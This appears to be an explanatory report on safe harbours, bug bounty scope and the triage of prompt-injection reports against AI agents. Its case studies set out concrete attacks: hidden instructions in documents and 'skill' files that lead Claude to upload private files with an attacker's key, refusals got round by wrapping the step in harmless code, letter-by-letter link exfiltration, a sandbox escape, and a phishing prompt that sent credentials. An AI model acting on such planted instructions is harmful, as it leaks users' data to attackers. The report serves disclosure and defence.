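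The study withholds most of the cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspensions were fair. It also draws on people who went ahead with their research, so it misses anyone deterred by the terms of service.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing models with public weights on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason Meta's Llama models are popular. But researchers can't use this method to find out whether a commercial assistant will leak its user's mail, because that depends on software that runs only on the vendor's servers.

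### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In the UK, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* protects computer material against unauthorised access or modification. The government promised researchers a legal defence in its National Cyber Action Plan of December 9, 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), but most of the plan depends on a bill the government has not yet published. Until Parliament passes such a defence, UK researchers depend on the system owner's permission.

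EU countries have their own criminal codes, so a researcher's legal position varies by country. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Germany's informatics society, the country's main professional body for computing, calls for changes to German computer crime law. The provisions at issue cover accessing or intercepting protected data, preparing to do either, altering data, and sabotaging computers. Trade-secret and copyright law can apply too. The society also wants better treatment of volunteer security researchers, so as of August 2026 it still thought that people who look for flaws in good faith lacked adequate protection.

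### What a safe harbour can and cannot promise

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers, or restrict their accounts, if they follow stated rules. The developer gives up its own claims and puts on record that it authorised the access, which is useful evidence under any law that punishes unauthorised access. But the developer can't bind prosecutors or authorise access to computers that belong to someone else.

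This second limit matters for agents because they are meant to work across services. OpenAI, for example, requires tests of Model Context Protocol (MCP) connections to "comply with the terms of service of any third parties". Suppose a researcher connects ChatGPT to another company's project-management service, hides an instruction in a task description, and watches the agent fetch private files. OpenAI can forgive what the researcher did to ChatGPT, but only the other company can permit an attack staged on its service. If the other company's terms forbid security testing, the researcher also breaks OpenAI's rule, even if the weakness is entirely in OpenAI's agent.

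Because MCP is an open standard, the researcher can usually set up a private MCP server filled with invented records and connect the agent to it. This test shows how the agent handles hostile text from a tool, but it misses flaws specific to the real service.

Developers make different promises to people who test for injection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its bounty policy, but it decides "in our sole determination" who has met that standard. It says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow the rules. The promise doesn't mention account suspension, and it may not cover tests of how Claude responds to hidden instructions, because the bounty excludes problems with a model's responses. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from February 2025, excluded adversarial testing of its models.

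OpenAI has been clearer on this point. The July 2024 version of its bounty rules extended the safe harbour to research on model behaviour, even though such research rarely earned a payment. Those rules also took precedence over any conflicting agreement, so a researcher could rely on them against a usage policy that forbids attacks. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules as the security programme, with several additions.

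GitHub promises not to sue, press for prosecution or notify the police over "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy. It also does more than the others to protect researchers from legal action by third parties. Before sharing even anonymous details of a report with another affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action. Anthropic protects the researcher's name but reserves the right to share report details with third parties as needed.

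Small changes in the definition of good faith can also matter. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same definition as the Justice Department, but requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". A company could read this wording to include reputational harm, which almost any published flaw might cause.

### The 2024 proposal and what companies have adopted

Longpre and colleagues argued that developers' existing safe harbours were too narrow because they covered conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but left out most research on how models behave. They proposed two voluntary commitments for developers.

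The first is a legal safe harbour. The developer would promise not to sue, treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under Section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else took legal action, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The developer would not be the only judge of good faith. These promises would cover only civil claims, and the proposal calls for governments to deal with criminal liability.

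The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also open a research access programme with independent review. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers, give them access under the institution's keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

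Attackers could claim to be researchers, so the proposal would judge people afterwards by whether they reported the flaw promptly, left other people's data alone and obeyed the law. This works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine the evidence, but less well for account suspensions, because a developer may need to stop an apparent attack within minutes. The technical safe harbour therefore depends heavily on advance vetting and quick appeals. Longpre and colleagues concede that a company could undermine the vetting by choosing a few friendly institutions.

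The Knight First Amendment Institute recounts that OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include research on model vulnerabilities after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Other developers were slow to follow. Eleven months after the proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne (2026) then turned much of the legal protection into standard text. Companies that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced on January 20, agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. It covers research on how AI systems behave, such as tests of unintended outputs and attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. An older HackerOne safe harbour, which companies can adopt separately,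 covers conventional security work. HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively.

HackerOne turns on the older safe harbour by default in new programmes, but a company has to choose the AI version, and can then switch it off only by going through HackerOne. Adopting the AI version doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could offer safe harbour to people who test its models and still refuse to pay for what they find.

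Anthropic runs its bug bounty on HackerOne, but its May 2026 policy reserves the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, which goes against HackerOne's advice. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research. Neither company responded to its request for comment.

Progress on protecting researchers' accounts has been slower. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to register with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne username. These labels could help its staff distinguish a test from an attack, but Anthropic doesn't promise in the policy to exempt labelled accounts from suspension or to restore those suspended by mistake.

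### Non-disclosure agreements

Some programmes offer researchers clearer permission in exchange for secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that defeat its filters must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to reveal the jailbreaks they find, even after Anthropic has fixed them. They also need consent to reveal details of the test questions, the filters, the models or the other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish the data that participants submit. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounty.

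There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The test questions concern biological threats, and Anthropic sometimes asks participants to test filters it has not released. A working universal jailbreak could help someone obtain dangerous information. Researchers might also hesitate to look for one without explicit permission.

These reasons are much weaker once a jailbreak has been fixed. A participant gets authorised access and perhaps a large bounty, but gives up the right to say what went wrong. The public then has to rely on Anthropic to report how often its filters failed and how seriously. Other developers with similar filters may never learn about the weakness. Some security firms refuse confidentiality terms altogether. Confidentiality could expire a fixed time after a repair for everything except the biological questions, which would stay secret permanently. This would meet most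 of the safety concerns while letting the public learn more.

Anthropic has loosened such terms elsewhere. Partners in Project Glasswing, who use its Mythos model for cybersecurity, used to have to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public. But they use Mythos to find flaws in software, so publishing their results doesn't show anyone how to defeat Anthropic's own filters.

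Reports of hijacked agents usually go to public programmes, which impose milder restrictions. Under its public bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. OpenAI's 2024 rules also required researchers to get its permission to publish, which it aimed to give within 90 days. If a company never replies, the researcher must either stay silent or break the policy and risk losing the safe harbour.

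### How to test without harming anyone

The published rules agree on most points. Researchers should use only their own accounts, stay within scope, avoid disrupting the service, and do no more than they need to prove the flaw exists. They must not trick the company's staff or demand payment for a report. Anthropic also excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions.

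For an injection test, this means the researcher sets up both sides of the attack, with one account for the victim and another for the attacker. They fill the victim's files with invented records and send any leaked data to a server that only they control. A made-up reference number in a fake tax return, for example, makes the leak easy to recognise in the server's log. Anthropic forbids researchers to exfiltrate or retain data they collect, but a demonstration of theft has to move some data. Using invented records also deals with this conflict.

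The researcher also needs to contain the hidden instruction. If it is on a public web page or in a popular code project, a stranger's agent may read it and follow it. Using a private page or a message between test accounts avoids this.

Researchers will find it harder to stop testing once they have proof of a vulnerability in an agent than in ordinary software, because one success is little evidence of how often the attack works. OpenAI requires injections to succeed at least half the time. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would succeed in five or more of ten attempts about 37% of the time, so ten attempts are too few to settle a borderline case. Repeating the test on invented records harms nobody, provided the traffic doesn't strain the service. The researcher should record every attempt, including the failures.

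If a test exposes real data, OpenAI's rules require researchers to stop at once, submit a report and delete every copy of the data. Anthropic asks researchers to disclose any accidental access in their report.

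## Which successful injections count as vulnerabilities?

A company may decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability even if the researcher followed every rule and showed an agent giving a victim's files to an attacker. Some security teams judge by outcome, so they count any leak of private data to an attacker as a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. Others treat a model's response to hostile text as a safety problem with no discrete fix, and send the report to a different team or a feedback form.

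### Judging by outcome

Piao and colleagues explain the first view by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. A command that leaks sensitive data through either one is a vulnerability, because security teams exist to protect properties such as confidentiality. Maria's tax return is no longer confidential, and it makes no difference to her that the code ran as written and only the model misjudged a paragraph.

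The outcome test also gives companies better incentives. A company that sorts reports by mechanism can exclude a whole class of data theft by calling it model behaviour. As the company's ordinary code improves, more of its remaining leaks will fit that description, so its programme will cover less and less of the danger. The outcome test also fits the repairs vendors usually make, which block the route by which data leaves and don't change the model.

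A hidden instruction in a job applicant's CV can make a screening tool give the recruiter a false recommendation without leaking data or changing any account. The criteria that Google (2023) published for AI bugs seem to include this case, since they accepted injections into tools whose responses guide decisions that directly affect victims. SecurityWeek's list of qualifying attacks for Google's October 2025 programme has no such category. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions in its summary of the rules that Google can accept other abuse issues at its discretion, which is now the best chance of a bounty for reporting the CV attack.

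### Judging by behaviour

In 2023, OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

This argument is serious because of how bounties work. A researcher reports a flaw, an engineer changes something, both confirm that the attack now fails, and the company pays and closes the report. If the only remedy is to retrain the model, the engineer can't fix the flaw right away. The next model may resist the reported wording but follow a paraphrase, which a researcher could submit for another payment. A company that paid for every variant could spend a lot without making its product much safer, and its engineers would have less time for the reports they could act on.

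Google excludes jailbreaks and other content problems from its bounty for several reasons. Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that "fully mitigating" jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Google's abuse rules also exclude using an AI product to do something harmful that other tools already make possible, such as answering a dangerous question whose answer is online. Google wants the bounty to give researchers quick, valuable rewards for security and abuse reports. Developers correct content problems by collecting many examples, so a single bad answer doesn't suit the bounty, and a feedback button can collect those examples more cheaply.

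The point about a user's own session is persuasive for rude or false answers. It is weaker for dangerous information, because the people at risk are outside the session. The forum post argues that developers should pay for such jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic do so in their private biology programmes. Anthropic's programme also shows that a company can run a bounty on model behaviour if it gives researchers a specific filter to defeat, because engineers can then improve that filter.

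None of this is a good reason to reject Maria's case. The attacker and the victim are different people, and Google itself pays for injections that leak a victim's data. The lack of a complete fix may be a reason not to handle a flaw through a bounty, but it doesn't show that there is no flaw, because the usual definition of a vulnerability doesn't require a complete fix to exist. Piao and colleagues observe that vendors who call these risks inherent are in effect shipping products they admit they can't directly fix. If so, users have more need to hear about the flaws.

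OpenAI has since moved towards the outcome view by accepting injections that hijack another person's agent.

### How 264 companies draw the line

Piao and colleagues provide the best evidence of how common each position is. Their study was first released in September 2025, revised in January 2026, and published at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. They drew their sample from the market research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI categories, to avoid companies that merely advertise themselves as AI businesses. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies, including model developers, makers of AI applications and coding assistants, and data science platforms.

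The researchers looked for each company's reporting channel in its "security.txt" file (a standard file that many websites use for security contacts), on the main bounty platforms, and through ordinary web searches. They found documents from 168 companies and divided each into up to fifteen elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled them by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, which indicates strong agreement after allowing for chance. They also used archived pages to trace 205 AI-related policy changes since 2018.

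Ninety-six companies, or 36%, had no reporting channel, while 40% ran a bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure policy, and 8% gave only a contact address. Just 18% addressed AI security explicitly. Model developers did best, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

The study then counted how often policies accepted or excluded each type of AI flaw. These are the types most relevant to agents, with a few for comparison:

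| Flaw, as the policy describes it | Accepted | Excluded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
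| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies accepted 91% of the flaws they defined by a security goal of the whole system, such as controlling access to data. They were much less willing to accept flaws defined by what a model writes. The theft of Maria's tax return could fall under data access, information disclosure, data leakage or prompt injection, and acceptance rates for these categories range from 67% to 100%. A researcher therefore has good reason to title the report "attacker can read a user's private files" and explain the injection further down.

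The 71% for prompt injection comes from fourteen mentions, so at most ten of the 264 companies, under 4%, expressly accepted prompt injection. Most of the others had not addressed the question.

Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for exclusion, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and four considered the risk low. Only two, one of them OpenAI, said they could not patch the flaw. Companies more often refuse reports because they see no harm in them than because the flaw has no discrete fix, though the debate focuses mostly on the lack of a fix. A researcher can answer the objection about harm with a better demonstration.

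Bounty rewards give some support to the outcome view. Of the 33 bounties with published reward information for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for conventional flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

#### Three profiles

The study groups the companies into three profiles. Forty-six (17%) were proactive, meaning they told researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and gave definitions or examples. Twenty-nine, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, only added AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.

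The largest group, 115 companies (44%), said nothing about AI flaws. The remaining 103 (39%) were restrictive, comprising the 96 without a channel and seven that expressly refused AI reports. Tripadvisor, for instance, declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible.

The silence is hard to interpret. Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors think their existing rules already cover AI flaws, but a company that had never considered the matter would also have no AI rules. The companies that handle the most reports, such as Google and Microsoft, have written special rules, which is evidence against that explanation. Written policies can also be a poor guide to decisions. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had no AI rules, yet it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run any code through its agent. Anthropic, one of the nine most encouraging companies, at first closed a report on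 Claude's file interface as out of scope.

Some of the classifications are out of date. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, so OpenAI would no longer belong among the companies that pay nothing for AI reports.

#### Policies and real incidents

Piao and colleagues compared policies with actual harm using 1,130 entries, up to December 2024, from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. About 320 involved companies whose policies mentioned AI. Of these incidents, 26% concerned discrimination and toxic content, 25% safety failures and limitations of AI systems, 15% misinformation, and 11% compromised privacy, the category closest to Maria's case. Only 5% of companies accepted reports of discrimination, toxicity or misinformation, although these problems accounted for 41% of incidents.

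This mismatch is only weak evidence that bounties cover the wrong flaws. The database relies on press reports and public submissions, and a chatbot's offensive answer makes an easy news story. A stolen file may never appear in the database if the vendor fixed the flaw quietly or nobody noticed the theft. Many of the agents that bounties now cover also went on sale after the period covered by the data.

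Piao and colleagues also found that policies lagged behind incidents and academic research. The database has incidents from as early as 2012, but the first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's exclusion in December 2018. According to the study, Asana, a project-management software company, accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020. That date looks doubtful, since Willison didn't name the attack until 2022. The delay is clearer for model extraction, which researchers demonstrated in 2016 and which Google and Microsoft first listed in 2023.

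### How often must an attack work?

Even a company that judges by outcome may refuse an attack that seldom succeeds. The forum post calls OpenAI's 50% threshold far too high, and it has a point, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

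$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and the chance first exceeds 50% at the seventh try.

Real attempts are often not independent. If a filter recognises the attacker's wording, it may block the same email every time, and the formula will overestimate the danger. An attacker can make repeated blocking less likely by rewriting the message between tries.

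Attackers can also send one message to many people. If 100,000 assistants read an email that hijacks 1% of them, the attacker can expect about 1,000 thefts on average, though the actual number is harder to predict if the assistants tend to fail together. A 1% success rate is far below OpenAI's threshold, but such an attack could cause more damage than a reliable one that requires the attacker to know the victim.

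The rate is also harder to measure than the rule makes it seem. Suppose the researcher who attacked Maria's assistant recorded seven successes in ten trials. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would do at least that well in 17% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 35% to 93%, so seven in ten doesn't establish a true rate above 50%. The same proportion in thirty trials, 21 successes, would be much better evidence, because an attack with a true rate of 50% would do at least that well only 2% of the time.

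Chance can also lead a developer to reject a researcher's attack that meets the developer's rule. If an attack has a true success rate of 60%, about one in six experiments of ten trials will produce fewer than five successes. OpenAI did not specify a number of trials in its announcement.

#### Why developers want a threshold

Models choose their words partly at random, so a patient tester can eventually get one to do almost anything once. A threshold screens out these flukes. It also helps engineers check their repairs, which they do by repeating the attack on the changed product. A rare attack usually fails even on an unrepaired product, so a few failures are weak evidence that the repair worked. The last column of this table gives the number of consecutive failures that an unrepaired product would produce less than 5% of the time.

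| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries | Failures in a row needed to check a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |

An engineer can check a fix by hand in a few minutes if the attack works 50% of the time. If it works 1% of the time, the engineer needs an automated test and a stable copy of the product. This is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but a fixed threshold is a crude way to get it. A researcher who reports 30 successes in 300 automated trials has shown that the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%, a more precise estimate than ten trials could give. The researcher has also given the engineers a test they can reuse.

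OpenAI may be more flexible than its announcement suggests. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes programme rules that accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher proves the result is "not a one-off fluke". The rules don't seem to explain how this fits with the 50% figure. A researcher with a serious attack that works 20% of the time should probably still submit it, with a long log of trials.

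Instead of setting a cut-off for success rate, a developer could pay less for an unreliable attack. Google's abuse rules, in a version from before its AI programme, used a similar scale that graded each flaw by impact and probability. A high-impact flaw could earn up to $13,337 if its probability was high, between $3,133.70 and $5,000 if medium, and $1,337 if low. Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim would notice, rather than the success rate per attempt.

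### "The user approved it" and "we already know"

A developer may acknowledge that data leaked but argue that the user allowed it. According to SecurityWeek's summary, Google's AI programme covers leaks of sensitive information "without user approval", so an attack could be out of scope if the user clicked to approve a permission prompt. OpenAI's rules set a stricter standard for consent. According to the forum post, they cover agents that act without the user's proper understanding or confirmation, or in ways that mislead the user.

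Suppose Maria's assistant asks, "May I search your files?" and she clicks yes because she wants her morning summary. She has approved a search, but not sending figures from her tax return to a stranger. Her approval would be a much stronger defence if the approval prompt had named the file and the destination, and if ordinary code had written it. If the model writes the prompt, the attacker's hidden paragraph can influence the explanation Maria sees and so help obtain her approval.

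User approval is better treated as a factor in an attack's severity. An attack that requires the victim to click through three clear warnings is less dangerous than one that needs no click. Google's abuse rules, for example, reduce rewards for flaws that need unusual user interaction.

The company's other defence is that it already knows about the issue, and the same rules make known issues ineligible for a reward. Refusing a reward is fair when another researcher has already reported the same leak, since the second report gives engineers little new information. It is less fair when the company knows only that models can follow hidden instructions and has not found the particular tool or link that leaks a user's files.

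Sometimes a company knows about a specific flaw and has decided to accept it. GitHub refuses certain AI reports for this reason, and Piao and colleagues quote its policy, which is to "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". Blocking every doubtful action would make an assistant tiresome to use, and GitHub can judge well how much inconvenience its customers would tolerate, but the risk also falls mainly on those customers. GitHub does accept some injection reports, and it paid Aonan Guan $500 for an injection that stole secrets through its Copilot Agent.

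Outsiders can rarely check such judgements. The forum post's author complains that OpenAI doesn't reveal which safety reports it has accepted or rejected, or why. When the author checked, the programme had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but the figures could also reflect low awareness of the programme or a narrow reading of what qualifies. The author suggests publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons but without details an attacker could use.

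## What happens between a report and a fix?

When a developer receives a report about a hijacked agent, its staff or the bounty platform's staff triage it by checking whether it is in scope, reproducing the attack, rating its severity and sending it to the team responsible. Engineers then change the product, someone repeats the attack on the new version, and a careful team keeps the attack as a test for later releases. The process can fail at any of these stages. Anthropic closed a report of data theft within an hour because a reviewer mistook it for a safety problem, and Claude Code needed a series of repairs because each one left a similar flaw in place.

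### What a useful report contains

In a 2026 post about its bounty, GitHub asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem with supporting evidence, and a statement of what an attacker can achieve. It treats a report as incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google now prefers reports that contain only a reproducer (a file or script that triggers the bug) and whatever else its engineers need to validate and route them. OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports.

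Reports about agents need more detail than this, because the result can depend on the model, the connected tools and chance. For the attack on Maria, a good report would include the following:

| Detail | Example | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product version | The model's name, the app's version number and the date | Another model may refuse the instruction, and the vendor may update either without notice |
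| Access route | The desktop app, connected to mail and file search | The web version may have other tools and network rules |
| Settings | All defaults | They show whether the victim had turned off a protection |
| Hostile content | The email as a file, marked as live attack text | A small change in wording can change the result |
| Trial counts | 21 successes in 30 fresh conversations | Engineers will know that a few failures don't disprove the report |
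| Proof of impact | A server log containing the invented reference number from the fake tax return | It proves that data left the system |
| Outbound route | A link that the chat window fetched for a preview | It identifies the component to repair |

### Reproduction and severity

Engineers should first repeat the attack with the researcher's exact set-up, then try other models and settings to see how far the problem extends. If they start with the newest model and it refuses the injected instruction, they may conclude that the flaw is gone when the route for sending data out is still open.

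Severity ratings work best for the conventional parts of an agent. Claude Code, for example, shows a dialog asking whether the user trusts a project folder before it acts on the settings inside. A malicious project could suppress that dialog, and OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.7 out of 10. The score is high because the attacker needs no account and can deliver the project over the internet, and a successful attack seriously damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is not higher because the attack depends on certain preconditions and on the victim opening the project.

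A severity score can also fail to reflect what an attacker could do next. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists a score of only 5.3 for a flaw that leaked a user's API key, the secret that gives programs access to a customer's account. Yet *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that one stolen key could expose the files a whole team kept in a shared workspace. Anthropic's interface blocked downloads of files that people had uploaded, so the two researchers, from the security company Check Point, had Claude generate a copy of one and downloaded that. A researcher who finds a leaked key should therefore show what it gives access to, without touching anyone else's files.

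### A theft reported as a vulnerability and closed as a safety issue

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude's code interpreter, the tool in which Claude runs programs, make requests over the internet. The default setting allowed only a short list of addresses, mostly sites that programmers install software from. Johann Rehberger, who publishes as Embrace The Red, noticed that the list also included Anthropic's own API.

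Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack that steals a user's private data. The victim asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. Following them, Claude copies private data into a file and uploads it through Anthropic's file interface, using an API key supplied by the attacker. In the demonstration, the stolen data was the victim's last conversation. The key determines which account receives the upload, so the file reaches the attacker's account without being sent to an unapproved address. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes.

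The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused it for a long time. A visible key seemed to trigger the refusals, and disguising it didn't reliably help. He eventually got the attack working again by surrounding the suspicious step with harmless code. The route for sending data out stayed open even while Claude was refusing.

Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered the flaw a model safety issue. He objected that the default network settings were at fault. On October 30, he added to his published account that Anthropic had confirmed that such data exfiltration flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Anthropic blamed a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* also covered the dispute.

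A safety team could only have made Claude more suspicious of hidden instructions, while the engineers who managed the network rules could stop the upload. A developer can avoid this kind of error by asking which component could have blocked the harm and sending the report to the team that owns that component. If both teams have something to fix, they should share one report so that neither closes it assuming the other is handling it.

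Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox, the restricted environment where Claude runs code, let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

### The same route in Claude Cowork

The route for leaking files stayed open after the label was corrected. In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read and change files in a folder the user selects. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that Cowork could leak files in the same way. Willison (2026) linked to the finding on January 14, 81 days after Rehberger's report.

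In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim gives Cowork a folder of property documents and uploads a Word file disguised as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude. The file hides its real instructions in tiny white type. Cowork uploads the largest document it can find to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The stolen document contains financial figures and partial social security numbers.

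PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. The stronger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records, but in a different scenario where a developer uploaded a malicious integration guide. This is good evidence that a better model alone would not have fixed the flaw. Without trial counts, though, we can't tell how much harder Opus was to exploit.

PromptArmor credited Rehberger with first discovering the flaw and wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. On January 16, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine, the simulated computer where Cowork runs code.

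Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later explained the fix. Cowork's network filter had checked only where a request was going, and it had to allow Anthropic's own address for the product to work. Inside the virtual machine, Anthropic added a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic. The proxy lets a request through to Anthropic only if the request carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

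Anthropic could not easily have made this check on its servers, where an upload with the attacker's key looks like any other customer's upload. Only the virtual machine can identify which user's session the request came from, and therefore which token it should carry.

The fix does essentially what Rehberger had proposed. Anthropic credits "a third-party disclosure" without naming the discloser. It gives no date for the fix and describes the change only in Cowork, so it is unclear when Anthropic closed the route in the chat product, where Rehberger found it. He had also warned that other addresses on the default list might allow similar thefts. Anthropic now recommends treating approval of an address as permission to use every function available there, so engineers have to review what each site can do as well as who runs it.

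SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) summarises a later report by researchers at the security company Armadin, who found two weaknesses in the Windows version of Cowork. The first let them run commands in Cowork's virtual machine with full administrator rights, and the second removed its network restrictions. This time the outcome was different, and Anthropic did not consider the report a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the victim's computer.

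That is a sound reason to rate the finding well below Rehberger's, since such an attacker can usually read the victim's files directly. But the attacker could still use the virtual machine to hide the theft. Anthropic acknowledges that the security software on company computers can't monitor activity inside it, and that Anthropic's event logs for administrators don't replace live monitoring.

### Which repairs guarantee the most

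Engineers can interrupt one attack at several points. The strongest guarantee comes from closing the outbound channel, provided that engineers have found every channel.

Willison (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a protection against data theft left a narrow channel open. Claude's web-fetching tool opened only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or linked from a page it had already fetched. This prevented an attacker from having Claude write private data into a new address, but Claude could still reveal data through the links it chose to follow. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions that led Claude to spell out facts about its user by following one link after another. The server's log recorded each letter, which let Paul recover the user's name, home city and employer.

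Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages. Claude can no longer use the tool to browse from page to page, even on legitimate sites. Fixes that close a channel typically remove some useful function as well.

Narrower permissions come next, and they limit what an attacker can steal or damage. Cowork, for example, keeps passwords in the computer's credential store, outside the virtual machine, so hidden instructions can't make code inside the virtual machine send them. Users can also make a folder read-only or forbid deletion. But permissions can't protect data that the agent needs for its task. An assistant that summarises a tax return must read it, and could leak it if it still had a way to send data out.

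A request for approval only gives the user a chance to refuse. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these requests. Most were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often people approved an attack, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as they received more requests. It then gave Claude Code a sandbox that allows changes inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. This cut requests by 84%, which should leave users with more attention for the rest. Cowork's users are less likely to be programmers, so asking them to judge a technical command gives them little protection.

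Filters give a weaker guarantee because they have to recognise an attack. Anthropic can use a small, fast model to inspect the results of tool calls before Claude reads them. It prefers this to searching the logs afterwards, where a hijacked agent's upload looks like any other authorised request. Claude Code's automatic mode also uses a classifier in place of some approval requests. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. These figures give an idea of how much a good filter can miss, though the test didn't measure resistance to injections.

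Retraining the model guarantees the least, since the new model may still follow a paraphrase of the reported attack. But it may prevent the most attacks in practice, and it can help with channels nobody has discovered yet. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

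Engineers can combine these repairs, and often should. After a report like Rehberger's, they could block the upload immediately and add the hidden instructions to the training data for a later model. The report should stay open until they have blocked the upload, because training a later model doesn't protect people who use the current one.

#### The phishing exercise

Training and filtering both rely on something looking wrong. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher used an email to trick a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request for help, and the prompt like a list of set-up steps. One step had Claude read the colleague's credentials for Amazon's cloud service, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

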